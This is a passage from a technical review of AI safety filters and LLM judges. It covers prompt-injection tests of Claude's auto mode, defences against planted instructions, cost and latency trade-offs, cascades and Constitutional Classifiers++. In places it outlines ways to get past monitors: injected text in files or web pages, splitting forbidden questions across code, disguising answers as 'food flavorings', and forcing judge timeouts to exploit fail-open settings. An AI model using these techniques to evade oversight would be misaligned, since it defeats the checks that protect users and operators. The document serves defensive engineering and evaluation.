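Anthropic commissioned the second test, on prompt injection, from Trajectory Labs. In each of its 72 scenarios, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or data theft. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

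The 720 trials with no success aren't independent, because each scenario was run ten times and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. It is safer to count the 72 scenarios. By the rule of three, that puts the true success rate below about 4%, compared with about 0.4% for 720 independent trials. The 4% limit applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way as these.

The attackers had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the test, and didn't adapt them to the tested models either. A real attacker can optimise attacks against the current version directly.

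The test's zero result is also weak evidence about the filter, because the Claude models gave in to only 0.09% of the attacks on average, or about 1 in 1,100, even with all permission checks off. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, and the result is mainly evidence that the models themselves resist this set of attacks.

The comparison with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, measures a filter's effect better. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on, so the reviewer stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for the test and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

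Tests can also account for persistence by counting an attack as successful if any of several attempts works. The Decoder reports that in such a test of prompt injection by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent, the Opus 5 success rate per attempt would be about 0.13%. A developer could publish either rate for the same model, but the 15-attempt rate is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience.

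Soon after auto mode became the default in August 2026, an outside researcher reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in 60% to 80% of trials, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. This is compatible with Trajectory Labs' finding of zero successes in 720, because Trajectory Labs tested a varied set of older attacks, while the researcher needed only one that worked. He says Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and doesn't guarantee security.

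Willison (2026), a blogger who has long warned about prompt injection, had asked for more independent confirmation when Anthropic published its results. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But he doubts that any version of it could stop a malicious software package and prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

### Keeping an attacker's text from the judge

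Anyone who can write part of the text an LLM judge reads can try to influence its verdict. For a coding agent, this includes whoever wrote any web page or file the agent opens. Anthropic defends against this by showing auto mode's judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If a planted instruction leads the agent to send passwords to a stranger's server, the judge can block the action without reading the instruction, because the tool call shows passwords going somewhere the user never mentioned.

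An injected instruction succeeds only if the probe that scans tool outputs misses it, the agent follows it, and the judge, which the attacker can't write to directly, approves the resulting action. Anthropic argues that getting past both the probe and the judge is much harder than getting past either alone. The Trajectory test can't confirm this, because nearly all the attacks failed even without the probe or the judge.

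Defence is harder when one agent gives part of a job to a second. The first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the second agent's transcript, so any task in them looks authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the judge on the task before the handover, while the transcript still shows that the agent chose it and the user didn't. It runs the judge again on all the second agent's actions once that agent finishes, in case something it read has hijacked it. If the judge flags a problem at this point, Claude Code passes the results on with a warning.

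Withholding text also hides facts that the judge could use, such as who owns the job that an agent wants to cancel. This may partly explain the high miss rate on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, where much depended on exactly what the agent was deleting or cancelling. Yet the judge did worse when it could see everything. Anthropic suggests that this is because a short transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to present its actions favourably.

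After Apollo's attacks, Anthropic added context from Claude Code's own checks, such as whether a code repository is public. An attacker who can only plant text in a web page can't easily falsify these facts. Anthropic has also told the judge never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even when the user asks. Text that resembles consent therefore shouldn't get these actions approved, though the judge still has to recognise the actions.

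Chat products can't use this defence in the same way, because the person typing the request may be the attacker and the filter has to process the request to classify it. An operator could run a second filter on the answer alone, but that filter would need the question to classify a short reply correctly, and the results of Eiras and colleagues suggest that the answer itself can cause the filter to misclassify it.

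## Measurements of cost and delay

An LLM judge costs money for every token it reads and writes, makes users wait, and sometimes fails to return a verdict. Commercial providers usually charge several times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads.

Suppose a judge costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. For each check it reads 500 tokens of policy, 500 of conversation and 500 of answer. Reading these 1,500 tokens for a million checks a day costs $3,000. A 10-token verdict adds $100, for a total of $3,100 a day, or about $1.1 million a year. If the judge instead writes 300 tokens of reasoning and verdict, writing also costs $3,000 and the total is $6,000 a day.

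A main model with the same prices would also cost $6,000 a day to read those conversations and write those answers. The judge that reasons therefore doubles the operator's bill, and the one that returns a short verdict raises it by about half.

Processing the policy costs $1,000 a day, even though it is the same in every check. Some providers offer prompt caching, which means they charge less for text their system has recently processed. A 90% discount on the policy would reduce the cost of the short-verdict judge from $3,100 to $2,200 a day.

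Guard models are much cheaper. LLMBase's price listing, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, gives a price of $0.20 per million input or output tokens for Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter guard model. At that price, a million checks a day with 10-token verdicts would cost about $300 a day. Operators who run a guard model on their own hardware pay for that hardware even when it is idle, so their cost per check depends on how much they use it.

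### How long a verdict takes

A language model writes one token at a time, so a judge that reasons before giving its verdict also makes users wait longer. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a range of guard models on the same task, including one of their own, which is in the last row of the table.

| Guard model (billions of weights) | Tokens written | Delay per text | F1 on requests |
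|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 3 | 29 ms | 68.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 3 | 62 ms | 65.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (8), loose mode | 12 | 64 ms | 83.7 |
| WildGuard | 21 | 74 ms | 77.8 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 54 | 244 ms | 79.9 |
| GuardReasoner (8) | 285 | 792 ms | 81.0 |
| REALGUARD (8) | 15 | 57 ms | 82.8 |

GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a label, took 12 times as long as Qwen3Guard and was slightly less accurate on requests. The two models had different training, so this doesn't show that reasoning is useless. But REALGUARD, which started from GuardReasoner's weights, did slightly better in a fourteenth of the time. It feeds its internal state back into itself for a few steps instead of putting its reasoning into words, then writes the label. If an auditor wants an explanation, a separate small model can write one afterwards, which adds about a quarter of a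 second.

The ratios in the table are more reliable than the times in milliseconds. Liu and colleagues processed eight texts at a time and report the time per text. GuardReasoner's figure is equivalent to 2.8 ms per token, which is very fast for a model of its size, so the team probably divided the time for each batch by eight. If so, a user would have waited up to eight times the reported time.

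Other measurements put the delay for a short verdict at under a tenth of a second. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 ms for guard models with 7 to 9 billion weights on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. A probe that used the main model's own computation added 4 ms. *Protect* (2025) reports that its filter takes a median of 65 ms to return a label for a text. The filter then writes its explanation in the background, so the user doesn't wait for it.

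General-purpose judges are slower, though published measurements are scarce. Wizwand's *Safety Guardrail Classification on 630-scenario real-world benchmark (independent set)*, which collects results from elsewhere, lists a median delay of 1,271 ms for the large general model DeepSeek-V3. The same model took 4,315 ms when run inside Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software. These figures probably come from the developers of AgentTrust, a competing tool that leads the list, so they are only a rough guide.

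Test conditions can also make a filter look faster than it is in live use. Artificial Analysis timed each guard model on 450 prompts, sent one at a time, and discarded 20 warm-up requests. It ran the models on some of Nvidia's fastest chips and measured the time on the same machine, so the results exclude queues and network delays. Only the time for OpenAI's hosted moderation service includes network delays.

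Some checks also take much longer than the typical one. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a very small filter that turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then classifies that list with a simple statistical model. One version had a median delay of 41 ms, but 1 request in 100 took 326 ms or longer. In a conversation with 20 messages and two checks on each, a user would have about a 33% chance of at least one such delay, assuming slow checks occur independently.

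### Before, during or after the answer

When a check runs can affect the user's wait more than how long the check takes. Suppose the main model takes half a second to produce its first token and then writes 500 tokens at 50 a second. The table shows when the user would see the first words with a guard model that takes 60 ms and with a judge that takes 1.3 seconds.

| What the operator checks | First words with the guard model | First words with the judge |
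|---|---|---|
| The request, before the main model starts | 0.6 s | 1.8 s |
| The request, while the main model starts | 0.5 s | 1.3 s |
| The answer, in blocks of 50 tokens | 1.6 s | 2.8 s |
| The finished answer | 10.6 s | 11.8 s |

If the guard model checks the request while the main model starts answering, the check adds no delay for the user. The operator holds back the answer until the verdict arrives and discards the answer if the filter blocks the request. The main model's work is wasted only on the small share of requests that the filter blocks.

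Running a safety filter in the background is unsafe if the agent might act before the verdict arrives. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter Uber uses on its customer-facing agents. The filter must approve each request before the agent starts and each response before the customer sees it, so neither check can run in the background. The team argues that calling a medium or large reasoning model each time would add too much delay.

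Checking the finished answer makes the user wait about ten seconds longer. The filter itself accounts for almost none of that time, so a faster filter would barely shorten the wait.

Checking in blocks is a compromise between holding back the whole answer and showing it unchecked. The user sees text about one block after the main model writes it, and the operator can stop an answer when it turns harmful. But a block can look harmless until a later one completes it, and each check needs the text that came before.

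Repeated checks therefore take a lot of computation unless the filter can reuse earlier results. With the token counts used above, ten checks on a 500-token answer would process 12,750 tokens in total, because each check covers the policy, the conversation and the answer so far. A single check on the finished answer processes 1,500. If the filter stores its earlier computation and processes only the new block each time, the ten checks also process only 1,500 in total.

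### When the judge doesn't answer

A judge can be unreachable, too slow, or unable to produce a readable verdict. In tests by She and colleagues, for example, the smaller gpt-oss model ran out of space while reasoning in about a fifth of cases. The operator has to decide in advance whether the product should block a request that has no verdict (failing closed) or allow it (failing open).

If a judge's outages happen at random, allowing the requests it can't check usually does less damage than blocking them. Suppose the judge is unavailable for 1 request in 1,000, in a product with a million requests a day of which 1,000 are harmful. Blocking the unchecked requests (failing closed) stops about 999 harmless ones a day, while allowing them (failing open) lets through about one more harmful request, on top of the 100 that a filter with 90% recall already misses.

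Letting requests through when the judge is unavailable, known as failing open, is much more dangerous when there are attackers. They can save their requests for an outage or try to cause one, perhaps with inputs so long that the judge times out. An operator can reduce this risk by falling back on a filter that needs little compute and has a strict threshold. For agents, the operator can keep allowing harmless actions such as searches and hold back payments or deletions until the judge is working again.

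A time limit also means that slow checks end without a verdict. With the delays reported in *Reflex-Guard*, a limit of 326 ms would cut off about 1% of checks. A product that handles about a million requests a day and blocks any request whose check doesn't finish would then block about 10,000 a day for this reason. That is about as many as a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would block by mistake.

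While developing its filters, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software infrastructure could act as jailbreaks. It recommends testing the complete system rather than only the classifier.

### Paying for a judge that reasons

OpenAI has published some figures on the resources written reasoning uses and what it achieves. Its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares its open judges with other OpenAI models, including Safety Reasoner, the internal judge it based them on. In one test, each model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if its verdict was correct under every policy.

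| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The scores for multiple policies understate how accurate the judges are under each policy. A judge that was right 86% of the time under each of five policies would be right under all five only 47% of the time if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. The scores are more useful for comparing models. The smaller judge did about as well as the one with six times as many weights, so an operator may gain little by paying for the larger one. All the results come from OpenAI, and its test with several policies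 isn't public.

According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. OpenAI also says gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and costly to run on all content, so the company uses small classifiers to choose what its own judge checks.

According to OpenAI, a reasoning judge does especially well when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for small classifiers, or when the operator has too few examples to train on. The operator also has to tolerate the delay. A company with a stable policy and years of labelled cases will probably do better with a trained classifier.

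In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing for safety reasoning, which means the judge added about 19% to the computing used for everything else. Anthropic's first-generation Constitutional Classifiers added a similar 23.7%. OpenAI often starts a new product with stricter policies and more computing for the judge, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. Both companies have since described ways to send less traffic to the check that uses the most computing.

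The reasoning that operators pay for is also an imperfect record of the decision. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that don't match the policy it was given. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning could therefore misunderstand the policy.

### What a cascade saves

In a two-stage cascade, every request pays for the cheap check and only some pay for the expensive one. If the checks cost *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the first escalates a share *e* of requests, the average cost per request is

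$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

At a million requests a day, the guard model would cost $300 a day and the reasoning judge $6,000. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate escalates 1.09% of all requests. A cascade that sends only those requests to the judge would then cost $300 + 0.0109 × $6,000, or about $365 a day, instead of $6,000.

The saving disappears only when *e* exceeds 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂. That threshold is 95% at these prices, but 67% if the cheap check costs a third as much as the expensive one.

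Cascades have a ceiling on recall, however good the judge is. A harmful request is blocked only if both checks flag it. If the first has recall *R*₁ and the second catches a share *s* of the harmful requests it receives, then

$$R = R_1 \times s \le R_1$$

because *s* can't exceed 1. A perfect judge behind a filter with 90% recall still leaves 10% of harmful requests untouched, since it never reads them.

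Operators can raise that ceiling by lowering the first threshold, which is why auto mode's first stage is instructed to block when in doubt. Suppose a lower threshold raises the guard model's recall to 98% and its false-alarm rate to 10%. The guard model then escalates about 10% of requests, and the cascade costs about $905 a day. For the extra $540 a day, the judge reviews 80 more harmful requests, at less than $7 each.

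The delay is spread less evenly across users than the cost. With a 60 ms guard model and a 1.3-second judge, most users wait 60 ms, but those whose requests go to the judge wait nearly 1.4 seconds. The median doesn't reflect the longer wait because it affects only a minority of users. Wizwand lists a median of 8.6 ms for AgentTrust with an LLM judge behind it, presumably because most test cases never reached the judge.

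### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented attempt to reduce these costs without weakening the filter is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), in which Anthropic compares four versions of its filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper starts with the weaknesses of the first generation, which checked requests and answers separately.

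Some attackers split a forbidden question into pieces, for instance as the outputs of functions scattered through a program, and told the main model to put it together. Others told the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that it looked harmless to a filter that couldn't see the request. These tricks also made the model worse at its task. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally and 32% or 49% under two such attacks.

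Anthropic replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then uses it as context to check the answer in batches of tokens as the main model writes it. The new classifier needed 50% more computing because a larger model now read the answers.

The next version was a cascade in which a first-stage classifier, about a third the size of the second, read everything and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a total compute of 0.33 + 0.10 in units of *c*₂, with 77% used by the first stage, which matches the share Anthropic reports. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 from the previous version. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier contributed a factor of 3, and the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8.

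The final version replaces the first stage with a probe on the main model's activations. At each token, the probe multiplies the activations from all the model's layers by learned weights and adds up the results. In training, Anthropic averaged these scores over 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

where *ψ* holds the activations at a token, and *W* and *b* are the learned weights and offset. A single odd token therefore can't set off the probe. In live use, a running average does the same job with less memory.

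Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score the exchange from the first words. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%. Anthropic instead gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful. The probe can then score the opening as safe without a penalty, but it is penalised heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

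Anthropic estimates that such a probe on an open 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

Combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers, whose scores on attacks were more alike. This is probably because the probe uses different information. The result is a counterexample to most evidence on stacked filters, which suggests that they make the same mistakes. However, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

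| Version | Computing, first generation = 100 | Live requests refused | Serious breaches found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for this study | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

(A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.)

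The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. If the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the formula predicts that the cascade will use about 8 times less compute than the previous one, and Anthropic reports the same factor. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The same external classifier would account for a larger share of total compute with a smaller main model.

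The size of the drop in the refusal rate depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from the 0.38% reported for the original system to 0.05% for the final version. Compared with the rebuilt first generation, which refused 0.073% of live requests, the drop is about 32%, and the two middle versions had lower refusal rates than the final one. These comparisons are rough because the versions ran on different models at different times. The final version's figure comes from a month in which it classified live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its verdicts.

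A 0.05% refusal rate means 500 refusals in a million requests. If 1 request in 100,000 asked for help with such weapons, at most 10 of those refusals, or 2%, could be correct. The live figures also don't measure recall, because nobody labelled the requests that passed.

The evidence on attacks is weaker than it looks in the table, because breaches were rare. If the first and last versions were equally hard to break, results at least this favourable to the last one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Four attacks on the first generation got all eight answers at the required level of detail, compared with one on the exchange classifier and none on the last two versions. But expert attackers outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final version had faced about 1,700 hours of attacks when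 Anthropic published, fewer than the prototype of the first generation withstood.

An operator who buys a ready-made filter can't reproduce most of this. Anthropic could read its main model's activations, train a probe for that model, and set the thresholds using its own traffic. It also paid attackers up to $35,000 to find weaknesses, and it guarded against a narrow group of harms that few users ask about. A broader policy would probably send more traffic to the stage that uses more compute.

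An operator who runs an open-weight model can build a similar probe, but has to recheck its threshold whenever the main model changes. Operators who rent a model through a commercial service usually receive only its text, so their first stage has to be a separate filter, which adds cost. In the example with a $300 guard model and a 1.09% escalation rate, that first stage accounts for over 80% of the bill, so a cheaper judge would save little.
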